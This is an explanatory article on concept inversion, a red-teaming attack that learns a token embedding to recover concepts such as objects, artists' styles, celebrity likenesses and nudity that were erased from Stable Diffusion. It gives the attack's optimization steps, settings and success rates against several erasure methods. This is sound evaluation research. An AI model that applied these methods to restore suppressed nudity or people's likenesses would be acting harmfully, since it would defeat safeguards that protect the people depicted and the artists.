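# Concept inversion: recovering erased concepts from image generators with learned embeddings

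## What does it mean to erase a concept, and what is a learned embedding?

Concept erasure is a family of techniques that stop a trained image generator from producing one particular thing, such as a painter's style, a class of object like chain saws, a person's likeness, or a whole kind of content like nudity. These generators are text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Concept inversion tests whether the erasure worked. The tester leaves the erased model unchanged and searches for a new input that makes it draw the erased concept again. This input is an invented "word" that exists only as a list of numbers.

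In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025) give the example of erasing an artist's style. After erasure, a prompt asking for a painting in that style should return pictures that bear no resemblance to the artist's work. They write this condition as $SD(y_{\text{erase}}) \notin \{x_{\text{erase}}\}$, where $y_{\text{erase}}$ is a prompt that includes the concept, $SD(y)$ is the image the generator makes from a prompt $y$, and $x_{\text{erase}}$ is any image typical of the concept. Read literally, the condition covers only prompts that include the concept. Elsewhere they set a stricter standard, that erasure should hold across all inputs. Much of the dispute over concept inversion is about the difference between these two standards.

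### From a prompt to a picture

Many of the erasure methods and attacks of 2023 used Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose developers published its weights (the numbers set during training). *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design, which moves denoising from pixels to a smaller, compressed space to save computation. This section uses the example prompt "A picture of a puppy" from *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a Calvin University teaching notebook that follows the prompt through the first stages of the code.

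A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 49,408 entries. "Puppy", for example, is entry 6829. The tokenizer then pads the sequence to a standard length of 77 positions. Each token's number selects one row of a table, and that row holds 768 numbers, called the token embedding. Concept inversion intervenes at this table. After the lookup, the model handles only vectors, and it will process any list of 768 numbers, whether or not it corresponds to a real word.

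The model adds a second vector to each token embedding to mark its position in the prompt, then passes the 77 sums to the text encoder. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It returns 77 vectors, each of which also depends on the tokens before it, so the vector for "puppy" contains information about earlier words in the prompt. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, the developers used the pretrained encoder and did not train it further.

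The picture begins as pure noise in a compressed grid called a latent. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the latent has 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, making it 48 times smaller than the pixel data. At each sampling step, the denoiser, a type of network called a U-Net, estimates the noise in the latent, and a scheduler removes part of that estimate. The notebook's first example takes 30 steps. After the last step, an image decoder expands the latent into pixels.

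The text influences the denoiser through its cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,c,\quad V=W_V\,c.$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's internal representation of it, and $c$ is the encoded prompt. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are matrices of learned weights, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each place in the picture produces a query (a row of $Q$) and compares it with 77 keys, one for each position in the prompt. The softmax turns the 77 match scores into weights that add up to one, and the place receives the weighted average of the 77 values in $V$. A patch of the picture where an ear is forming might take most of its information from the vector for "puppy" and very little from the vector for "of". $W_K$ and $W_V$ act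 only on the text, which makes them a convenient target for anyone who wants to change how a word affects the picture.

### The noise-prediction loss and guidance

The denoiser acquires its skill by predicting noise that the developers themselves have added. They take an image with its caption, compress the image, mix in random noise, and measure the error of the prediction:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{E}(x),\,c,\,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\Big[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

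In this formula, $x$ is a training image, $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder that compresses it, and $z$ is the resulting latent. The noise $\epsilon$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The timestep $t$ sets how much of this noise is mixed into $z$ to produce the noisy latent $z_t$. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, estimates the noise from $z_t$, the encoded caption $c$ and $t$. The double bars with the exponent denote the sum of squared differences between the true and estimated noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over images, captions, noise samples and timesteps. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make $L$ small.

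A caption lowers the error because knowing what a picture shows makes it easier to separate the picture from the noise. Conversely, if a vector $c$ gives a low error on pictures of puppies, then $c$ is a good description of a puppy for this denoiser, regardless of which words, if any, produced it.

At sampling time, most users exaggerate the effect of the prompt. The technique comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, and in the notation that the erasure literature uses it reads

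$$\tilde\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big).$$

The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ is the prediction without a prompt, which Stable Diffusion obtains by encoding an empty string. The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$ is the prediction with the prompt, $\alpha$ is the guidance scale, and $\tilde\epsilon_\theta$ is the combined prediction that the sampler actually uses. *Generative Models* (2026) distinguishes the cases: a scale of 0 ignores the prompt, a scale of 1 gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and anything above 1 also pushes away from the prediction without it. A common setting is 7.5. Suppose that for one number in the latent the prediction is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. The sampler then uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight $w$, as $1+w$ times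 the prediction with the prompt minus $w$ times the one without, so $\alpha = 1+w$.)

Guidance increases fidelity but reduces variety. It needs a denoiser that can work with and without text, so Stable Diffusion 1.4's developers dropped the caption from 10% of the examples in its last stage of training. The difference inside the brackets is the model's estimate of what the prompt contributes to the picture. This matters for erasure because a developer who can compute that contribution can also subtract it.

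### Why developers erase after training

Image generators train on enormous collections from the internet and learn things their developers would rather not distribute. Developers can filter the data and train again, as Stability AI did for explicit images with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, report that this took 150,000 GPU-hours on a dataset of five billion images. (The model card for the first version gives the same figure for its training.) They ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 test prompts, and a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a reduction of a little under half. Users also complained that the filtering might have harmed picture quality in general. Each new problem found after release would require another training run.

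Screening the finished pictures is far cheaper. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that did this, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch it off. A 2022 Reddit tutorial offered instructions for doing so in five seconds.

Concept erasure sits between these options. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method Gandikota and colleagues propose, needs the name of the concept but no images. It fine-tunes the existing denoiser (continues its training briefly with a new goal) for 1,000 small updates, each on one example. This takes very little compute compared with 150,000 GPU-hours, which explains why the idea caught on so quickly.

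*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) sorts the available countermeasures into dataset filtering, screening of outputs, fine-tuning, and guidance during generation. Only the last two count as concept erasure in the sense used here, and they correspond to its two families:

- Methods that change weights. Some, like ESD, fine-tune the denoiser. Others, like Unified Concept Editing (UCE), calculate new cross-attention weights directly from a formula, with no training loop.
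- Methods that steer sampling. These leave every weight alone and alter the guidance formula while the picture forms, so that each step moves away from the unwanted concept. Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion are the usual examples.

Steering works as a safeguard only while the company controls how sampling runs, as it does when it offers the model through its own website. Once the weights are public, a user can remove the steering by running the ordinary sampling code. Methods that change the weights were expected to keep working in that situation, and they attracted most of the later research. ESD and UCE remain standard points of comparison. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) benchmarks against both and includes attempts to recover the erased concepts as a regular part of its evaluation.

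### Textual inversion

Researchers later tested these promises with textual inversion, an existing method built for another purpose. A person who wants pictures of their own cat on a beach has no word for that particular cat, and even a long description loses the details. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) proposed adding the missing word to the model's vocabulary.

The user supplies a handful of images, typically three to five, and chooses a placeholder word, written $S_*$. The placeholder gets its own token embedding, a single vector $v$, which starts as a copy of the embedding for a rough description such as "cat". Then the optimization begins. At each step the program takes some of the images, adds noise, inserts the placeholder into a neutral sentence such as "A photo of $S_*$", and measures the error of the denoiser's prediction. From that error it calculates,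 back through the denoiser and the text encoder, which small change to $v$ would have reduced it, and it makes that change. The weights of both networks stay frozen throughout. Formally, the program looks for

$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\,L(v),\qquad L(v)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,c(y,v),\,t\big)-\epsilon\big\rVert_2^2\Big],$$

where $x$ now ranges over the user's few images, $y$ ranges over the neutral sentences, and $c(y,v)$ is the encoded sentence with $v$ in the placeholder's slot. The expression $\arg\min_v$ means the value of $v$ that makes the rest as small as possible. This is the noise-prediction loss again with the roles exchanged. In training, the captions are given and the weights move; in textual inversion the weights are given and one word of the caption moves.

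Gal and colleagues used an earlier latent diffusion model with 1.4 billion parameters and a different text encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They ran 5,000 steps for each concept, which took about two hours on two GPUs. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the same procedure trains 768 numbers.

One vector was enough. Versions with two or three learned words reproduced the subject about equally well, but those words were much harder to use in new sentences. The farther an embedding was from those of real words, the better it captured the subject's details, but the worse it combined with other text. The method also worked for styles, in sentences such as "A painting in the style of $S_*$", and Gal and colleagues warned that people might use it to copy artists without their consent.

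Someone typing a prompt can only use the 49,408 vectors in the table, while a learned embedding can lie anywhere in the 768-dimensional space, including places that no typed text reaches. This matters for erasure because a developer who checks an erased model by typing the concept's name, its synonyms and a few hundred related phrases has tested only a small fraction of the inputs that the model accepts.

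### The claim under test and the attacker's powers

Gandikota and colleagues describe the removal of a concept as permanent in their abstract and add that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". They conclude in their introduction that the edited weights are safe to distribute. Elsewhere in the paper, they say only that erasure is difficult, or not easy, to circumvent. A single clean recovery of an erased concept refutes the stronger claim, but whether it refutes the weaker one depends on how much effort the recovery took.

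In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on seven methods, all of which appeared or were published in the first nine months of 2023. Five of them change weights and two steer sampling. The paper begins with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker has and may do. The attacker has the weights and all the components of the erased model, and knows which erasure method the developer applied. The attacker also has example images of the concept, which can be found with an image search, and a moderately large amount of computing power. The only restriction is that the attacker may not modify the erased model's weights.

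The rule against changing the weights is best understood as a way to make the test informative. A real attacker with the weights on their own disk could change them at will, and would probably find that the easiest route. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning the erased model on enough example images would trivially restore the concept. They exclude fine-tuning because it can also teach a model something it has never seen, so a concept that returns may have come from the attacker's images rather than from anything left in the model. With the weights frozen, the attacker contributes only a single vector, and everything else that goes into the picture has to come from the network as the developer released it. In their appendix, Pham and colleagues concede that the scenario has limited practicality, but defend it for what it reveals about the erasure methods.

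Even under this rule, the learned vector might supply the erased concept itself, because Gal and colleagues designed textual inversion to capture things for which the model has no word, such as a particular toy or teapot. To test this, Pham and colleagues trained two small diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and the other on nine. They also tried textual inversion in Stable Diffusion 1.4 on concepts that were common in its training data and on concepts that were probably absent. In both experiments, textual inversion worked significantly worse for what the model had not seen. It did not fail outright, however, so the results are weaker evidence that the vector does not supply the concept itself than a complete failure would have been.

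## How does the attack find an embedding that brings the concept back?

Concept inversion applies textual inversion to the erased model. The attacker adjusts one token embedding until the model's denoiser accurately predicts the noise in pictures of the erased concept. Pham and colleagues used this standard procedure against all five weight-changing methods they tested, but had to alter the objective for the two steering methods.

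### One step of the optimization

The placeholder's embedding usually starts as a copy of some ordinary word's. Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025), in *SuMa*, which proposes an erasure method meant to resist inversion, started from the word "toy". The program then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks an example image and compresses it into a latent $z$.
2. It draws a random timestep $t$ and random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes them into the latent: $z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The constant $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as $t$ grows, so the picture is still recognizable at small $t$ and almost gone at large $t$.
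3. It inserts the placeholder into a sentence such as "A photo of $S_*$" and encodes the sentence. The placeholder affects its own position and every later one, including the padding.
4. The frozen denoiser predicts the noise from the noisy latent and the encoded sentence, and the program computes the squared error.
5. The program traces the error back through the denoiser and the text encoder to the placeholder's embedding $v$, and changes $v$ slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

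For an erased object, Pham and colleagues used 30 example images and 1,000 steps, with four images in each step and a learning rate of 0.005, on one A100 GPU. That makes 4,000 noisy examples, so each image was used about 133 times, with fresh noise each time. For painting styles they used only six images, and for people's likenesses they used 25 images and 5,000 steps.

In this loop, the program compares the true noise with the denoiser's prediction for the prompt, without classifier-free guidance. The attacker uses guidance only afterwards, when generating pictures.

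### What the gradient measures in an edited denoiser

The gradient is a list of 768 numbers, one for each entry of $v$, which give the rate at which the error would rise if that entry increased. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_v L = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial c}{\partial v}\right)^{T}\left(\frac{\partial \epsilon_{\theta'}}{\partial c}\right)^{T}\big(\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon\big)\right],$$

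where $\theta'$ stands for the erased model's weights and $c$ for the encoded sentence. Reading from the right, the formula takes the current mistake in the noise prediction, multiplies it by the sensitivity of that prediction to the encoded sentence, and multiplies again by the sensitivity of the encoded sentence to the embedding.

ESD shows what this means after an erasure. As Pham and colleagues summarize it, ESD trains the denoiser toward a new target whenever the prompt names the concept:

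$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\eta\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big].$$

ESD thus takes the prediction without a prompt and subtracts the word's contribution (the bracket), scaled by $\eta$. Suppose that for one number in the latent of a church photograph the true noise is 0.30, and the original model predicts 0.20 without a prompt and 0.28 with the word "church". With $\eta=1$, ESD trains the model to predict 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12 when given "church". This raises the squared error with the word from 0.0004 to 0.0324. The error without a prompt was 0.01, so the word now makes the prediction less accurate than using no prompt.

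If the placeholder starts as a copy of "church", the prediction in this example is 0.18 too low, and the gradient points toward changes to $v$ that raise it. The program does the same for all 16,384 numbers in the latent and averages over the images in the step. Since it computes the gradient through the edited weights, the attacker does not have to work out what the edit did. ESD set a target only for prompts that name the concept, so the denoiser may still give good predictions on church photographs for some other encoded sentence. If it does, the search can move toward that encoded sentence. If no such sentence existed, the error would stop falling while still high.

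An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that the search finds embeddings unlike those that worked before erasure. They ran textual inversion on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 for five concepts and kept the embeddings from steps 300 to 500, all of which produced the concept. They then erased one of these embeddings with Concept Ablation, a method that fine-tunes the model to treat the target like a harmless anchor concept. The other saved embeddings also stopped producing the concept. Their cosine similarity to the erased one (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was between 0.6 and 1. A new search on the erased model recovered the concept by step 300, with embeddings whose similarity to the old ones was only 0.3 to 0.4.

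An embedding can reach a low error without recovering the concept. At small timesteps, the noisy latent still shows the church, so the denoiser can do fairly well even if the embedding describes the church poorly. But generation starts from pure noise, so the subject has to come from the embedding. Testing an attack therefore requires generating a batch of new images with the embedding and checking whether they show the church.

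### "Church", erased and recovered

For their object tests, Pham and colleagues erased each class with ESD-u, the variant of ESD that edits the denoiser's layers outside cross-attention, so the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, which carry the text into the picture, kept their original values. They then generated 500 images and classified them with ResNet-50, a model trained on ImageNet. They counted an image as a church only if "church" was the model's top prediction.

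Before erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 passed this test on 79.6% of its images. After erasure, it passed on only 0.8% (4 of 500) with the prompt "A photo of a church". When the learned embedding replaced the word "church", the erased model passed on 87.4% (437 of 500).

The last figure is higher than the first, and with 500 images the gap is too large to be sampling noise. The attacker fitted the embedding to 30 chosen photographs, so it may produce more typical churches than the word does, and these would be easier to classify. The gap therefore doesn't show that erasure improved the model's images of churches. A fairer baseline would be an embedding learned from the same photographs on the unerased model. "Church" is also one of the attack's better results against ESD, where the average over ten object classes was 60.1%.

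The attack trains only the embedding, which is tiny compared with the denoiser. The denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 860 million weights, roughly 1.1 million for every number in the embedding. At ordinary precision, the embedding takes up three kilobytes, less than a small thumbnail of one of the 30 photographs, so it cannot hold the stonework, windows and perspective of 437 different churches.

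### Searching among real words instead

Other attacks look for a hard prompt, made of tokens already in the vocabulary. The best known is UnlearnDiffAtk, from Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*. They start from the observation that a diffusion model can double as a classifier: of several candidate prompts, the one that gives the lowest noise-prediction error is the best label for an image. They therefore look for a prompt that would be a good label for a picture of the erased concept. After a mathematical bound removes the competing labels from the formula, the problem becomes

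$$\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_{\mathrm{tgt},t},c',t)\big\rVert_2^2\Big],$$

where $z_{\mathrm{tgt},t}$ is the noisy latent of one target picture and $c'$ is the encoded adversarial prompt. This is almost the loss that concept inversion uses. The difference lies in what the attacker may vary. UnlearnDiffAtk places three to five tokens in front of an ordinary prompt, which still contains the erased word, and it searches again for every new prompt. For "Church with snowy background." it found the prefix "rundreamed niece".

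The supplement to *SuMa* explains how the search is restricted to real tokens. The program maintains a matrix $X$ with $k$ rows, one for each token in the prompt, and $L$ columns, one for each vocabulary entry. The numbers in each row are non-negative and add up to one (the matrix is "right-stochastic"). The program changes the largest number in each row to 1 and the rest to 0, which gives a matrix $Y$. It then computes the prompt as $c=YZ$, where $Z$ is the table of token embeddings, so the multiplication copies $k$ rows out of the table. After each update, a projection makes the rows of $X$ non-negative again, with each adding up to one.

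For an object, $k$ is 3 and $L$ is 49,408, so the program adjusts 148,224 numbers, far more than the 768 of concept inversion. Yet the result can only be one of about $1.2\times10^{14}$ three-token sequences. If the best direction for lowering the error points into the space between two words, a hard prompt must use one of those words, while a free embedding can move any distance in that direction. According to the supplement, the search is narrower because $X$ must stay right-stochastic. But most of the narrowing comes from rounding to 1s and 0s, because without that step $X$ could produce any weighted average of vocabulary embeddings.

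One free vector cannot do everything that three tokens can, because they occupy three positions in the prompt, but in practice the overlap seems large. When Nguyen and colleagues erased three successively learned embeddings of each concept from a model, UnlearnDiffAtk also almost always failed, with an average success rate of 1.52%.

In *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of search with their own method, SubAttack. Like concept inversion, SubAttack learns new embeddings, but it builds each one as a weighted sum of vocabulary embeddings, with no negative weights. For "church", the embeddings with the largest weights include those for "kirk" and names from the Bible. The table gives their results on ESD with "church" erased, over 900 combinations of a prompt and a random seed. The average times include generating the image, with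 the time spent learning an embedding spread over all 900 combinations.

| Attack | What it may choose | Churches recovered | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The original prompt | 9.3% | – |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | A few vocabulary tokens, found anew each time | 51.7% | 906.6 |
| Concept inversion | One free vector, learned once | 82.0% | 11.4 |
| SubAttack | Five mixtures of vocabulary embeddings, learned once | 91.3% | 54.2 |

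The 82.0% is close to Pham and colleagues' 87.4%, although the prompts were more varied. SubAttack's lead is harder to interpret, because it learns five embeddings and counts a success if any of them works, while concept inversion learns only one. Concept inversion searches a larger space than UnlearnDiffAtk, but UnlearnDiffAtk still beat it in five of the twelve pairings of a concept and an erasure method that Chen and colleagues tested. A larger space contains better solutions, but the optimizer still has to find them. UnlearnDiffAtk also has the advantage of tailoring its answer to each prompt and seed, and its answers can be typed into a prompt.

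### From a general category to the particular concept

The embedding acquires the concept in stages. Nguyen and colleagues saved it at several points during 500-step searches and generated pictures from each version. At step 30, the pictures had little to do with the target. At step 50, they showed the general category, such as a cat for Grumpy Cat (a particular cat famous on the internet) or a robot for R2D2. At step 70, they were close to the target. These step counts depend on the starting word and the learning rate, so they do not apply to Pham and colleagues' 1,000-step runs, but the stages probably occur in the same order there.

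A likely reason is that capturing what the example images have in common lowers the error at every step, so those updates add up. Finer details are visible in only some of the images and at some noise levels, so their updates take longer to accumulate.

The same experiments include a numerical check, which is stronger evidence than pictures judged by eye. The SuMa method erases a concept by redirecting its learned embeddings toward a harmless substitute, and Nguyen and colleagues tried embeddings from different steps as the substitute. Concept inversion later recovered English springers, garbage trucks and golf balls in 12% of images on average when the substitute came from step 50, and in 56% when it came from step 70. One would expect this increase if the supposedly harmless step-70 substitute already contained much of the concept.

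The early embedding also differs from the embedding of the ordinary word. For R2D2, the early embedding was 0.64 from the final one, while the embedding of the written term was 1.23 from it. For garbage trucks, the difference was smaller, with distances of 1.05 and 1.28. It is partly expected that the early embedding is closer, since it lies on the path to the final one. Still, the distances mean that embeddings in quite different places can produce the same general category.

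Nudity is an exception. According to the supplement to *SuMa*, the early steps reached this concept directly, without first going through a more general stage. Nudity is itself a broad category, so the first thing the search finds may already be enough.

### Placing the recovered concept in new scenes

An embedding that could only reproduce its training photographs would be a weak result. Pham and colleagues therefore borrowed two scores from Gal and colleagues, both of which use CLIP to turn images and texts into vectors and compare them by cosine similarity:

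- Reconstruction. The tester generates 64 images from "A photo of $S_*$" and averages their similarity to the training images.
- Editability. The tester generates 64 images for each of several harder prompts, such as "A photo of $S_*$ on the moon" or "An oil painting of $S_*$", averages their CLIP vectors, and compares the result with the text of the prompt, leaving out the placeholder.

Pham and colleagues learned embeddings on each erased model and on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The scores were similar across models, all within a few hundredths of 0.72 for reconstruction and 0.20 for editability. By these measures, a recovered concept was about as usable as one learned on the original model.

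However, a model could score well on both reconstruction and editability without ever drawing a church on the moon. Reconstruction is measured using only the plain prompt, and editability ignores whether the concept appears, so an empty lunar landscape would score well for "on the moon". Gal and colleagues found that human rankings of the same models followed the CLIP scores, but they asked about likeness and fit to the text in separate questionnaires.

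Chen and colleagues' 82.0% for "church" comes from many different prompts, so the object does appear outside the plain sentence, although the classifier does not check the rest of the scene. In their sample images for nudity, however, concept inversion recovered the concept but not the requested backgrounds, while SubAttack produced both. These are selected examples for one concept, with no score, but they fit the trade-off between likeness and easy editing that Gal and colleagues had found in ordinary textual inversion. SubAttack's mixtures are built from real words, which may be why they combine better with the rest of the prompt. An attacker who wants more control over the scene can also lower the learning rate, which made editing easier but reduced likeness in Gal and colleagues' tests.

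## How did it defeat methods that change the model's weights?

Pham and colleagues attacked five methods that change the denoiser's weights: ESD, concept ablation, UCE, Selective Amnesia and Forget-Me-Not. Together with the two steering methods, these were all the concept erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of. When the prompt named an erased object, a classifier recognized the object in an average of 3.5% of images across the five methods. When the learned embedding replaced the name, the average rose to 50.0%, compared with 77.9% for the original model. Every method failed on some concepts, but in a few cases the attack recovered nothing.

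The attack has since become a standard test. *TINA* (2026), which introduces a newer attack, still uses it as one of five baselines.

### Four kinds of concept

Pham and colleagues erased objects, people, painting styles and nudity, and measured each kind differently. The objects were the ten classes of Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with easily recognizable classes. They scored each class the same way they scored churches. The people were two famous actors. For each actor, they generated 500 images and checked them with the GIPHY celebrity detector, a classifier that recognizes well-known faces.

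For styles they relied on human judgment. Fifty participants gave 96 ratings each. A participant saw five real works in a style and one further image, which could be another real work, a picture from an erased model prompted with the artist's name, or a picture made with the learned embedding. The participant then rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the further image had the same style. (The paper's list of six styles names one artist twice, so it identifies only five.)

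For nudity, Pham and colleagues used I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that can lead to inappropriate images, though many of the prompts are not explicit. They ran the prompts on the original model and searched the images with NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts. They trained the attack on the 382 images in which NudeNet found any. They then put the placeholder in front of all 4,703 prompts, ran these on each erased model, and counted detections again.

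When a method's developers had released an erased model, Pham and colleagues attacked it. Otherwise they ran the developers' code, and for some concepts they had to choose the settings themselves. Those choices matter for the cases where the attack failed.

### Methods that retrain the noise prediction

*Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Bui, 2025) divides the weight-changing methods into two groups. Output-based methods train the denoiser to predict different noise when the prompt names the concept. ESD, concept ablation and Selective Amnesia all retrain the noise prediction. Attention-based methods change how the text enters the denoiser. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) instead distinguishes making a concept less likely from interfering with the guidance that leads sampling to it.

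ESD starts from a formula for how often the erased model should produce each image:

$$P_{\theta'}(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_\theta(x)}{P_\theta(c\mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

Here $P_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the original model produces the image $x$, $P_\theta(c\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ shows the concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. With $\eta=1$, the probability of an image that has a 1% chance of showing a church rises 100-fold relative to that of an image that certainly shows one. The formula covers every image, whatever the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues convert it into the noise-prediction target that subtracts the word's contribution, which covers only prompts that name the concept. During training, the new model generates partly denoised images from the concept's name, and a frozen copy of the original model supplies the target.

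ESD has two variants, and neither changes the text encoder. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for styles, because its effect depends on the artist's name appearing in the prompt. ESD-u, the variant from the church example, changes only the other layers. These layers help form a car even when the word "car" isn't in the prompt, so they use ESD-u for nudity and objects, which they want to remove whatever the prompt says. When they erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, aspects of the style also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles.

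The attack raised the average share of ESD-u's images that showed the erased object from 0.2% to 60.1%, even though ESD-u might seem well protected against an embedding that avoids the concept's name. Pham and colleagues attacked models that had erased their concepts well. They trained these models with ESD-u's recommended settings, and before the attack the erased class appeared in 0.2% of images on average, and churches in 0.8%. The ESD paper reported 12.6% and 54.2%. The two teams worded their prompts slightly differently ("a photo of a" and "an image of a"), but this seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

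Concept ablation trains the model to respond to the concept's name as it responds to an anchor concept. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replace Grumpy Cat with "cat", for example, and Van Gogh's paintings with paintings in general. For Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 images from them, and then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. The training minimizes

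$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\,\big\lVert \mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c_a,t)\big]-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c_e,t)\big\rVert_2^2\Big],$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent of an anchor image, $c_a$ is the encoded prompt with the anchor, $c_e$ is the same prompt with the erased concept, and $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the timestep. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that the program treats the anchor prediction as fixed and moves only the other prediction toward it. One concept takes about five minutes.

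Kumari and colleagues compared changing the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ in cross-attention, changing the embedding of the concept's name, and changing the whole denoiser. Changing only the embedding worked at least as well as changing cross-attention when the name was spelled correctly in the prompt, but a small misspelling could bring the concept back. Changing cross-attention kept the concept erased even when its name was misspelled. Bui points out that text-side edits are also weak because anyone who has the model can swap the original text encoder back in.

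Kumari and colleagues promised less than Gandikota and colleagues did. After they ablated Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced the famous picture, and they had to ablate that phrase separately. They also wrote that someone might recover a concept by optimizing a text prompt, and the attack confirmed that concept ablation had this weakness.

Selective Amnesia, by Alvin Heng and Harold Soh, adapts techniques from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn new tasks without losing old ones. In the summary that Pham and colleagues give, training minimizes a loss that amounts to

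$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\log p_{\theta'}(x\mid c_e)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim r}\log p_{\theta'}(x\mid c_r)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta'_i-\theta_i)^2.$$

The term with $q$ trains the model to produce substitute images when the prompt names the erased concept $c_e$. The sum penalizes changes to each weight $\theta_i$ in proportion to its Fisher information $F_i$, which measures how strongly the model's behavior depends on that weight. The factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The term with $c_r$ trains the model on images of other concepts, drawn from $r$, so that it can still generate them. Heng and Soh added the substitutes because they found that only lowering the probability of the concept's own images could give poor results.

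The penalty keeps the most important weights close to their original values. Some of those weights probably also help to generate the erased concept, since images of churches contain walls, windows and sky, as do images of many other subjects.

Heng and Soh provided scripts for training the model to replace the two actors with clowns or middle-aged people, and nudity with clothed people. Pham and colleagues had to adapt the scripts for everything else. For styles, they used photorealistic pictures as substitutes and changed the cross-attention layers. For objects, they used kangaroos and changed the other layers.

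### Methods that change the attention

UCE edits only the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The text encoder and the rest of the denoiser stay as they were. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, choose each new matrix $W$ to minimize

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\big\lVert Wc_i-W_0c_i^{*}\big\rVert_2^2\;+\;\sum_{c_j\in P}\big\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\big\rVert_2^2,$$

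where $W_0$ is the original matrix, $E$ is the list of concepts to erase and $P$ is the list to preserve. The sum over $E$ asks that the encoded name $c_i$ produce the keys and values that a replacement $c_i^*$ used to produce. For an artist's name, the replacement might be "art"; for nudity, it is an empty prompt. The sum over $P$ asks that the preserved concepts keep their old keys and values. The whole edit takes less than a minute.

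The edit can also erase many concepts at once. When Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased 100 artists while trying to preserve 900 others, the CLIP score on ordinary prompts fell only from 31.32 to 30.08. When they erased 500, it fell to 21.06 and image quality collapsed. UCE is still used because it is fast. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes it as a baseline because it needs no retraining and suits any model with this kind of cross-attention, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) extends the edit to produce sparse matrices, which have many zero entries.

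Forget-Me-Not works on the attention weights themselves. During training, the program records how much attention each place in the picture pays to the tokens of the concept's name, and minimizes the sum of the squares of these numbers:

$$L=\sum_{a\in A}\lVert a\rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is the set of attention maps for those tokens. If the training succeeds, almost no part of the picture draws information from the vector for "church". The developer has to specify the embeddings in advance, either by looking up the tokens of the name or by running textual inversion, the procedure on which the attack itself relies. The loss covers those embeddings and no others.

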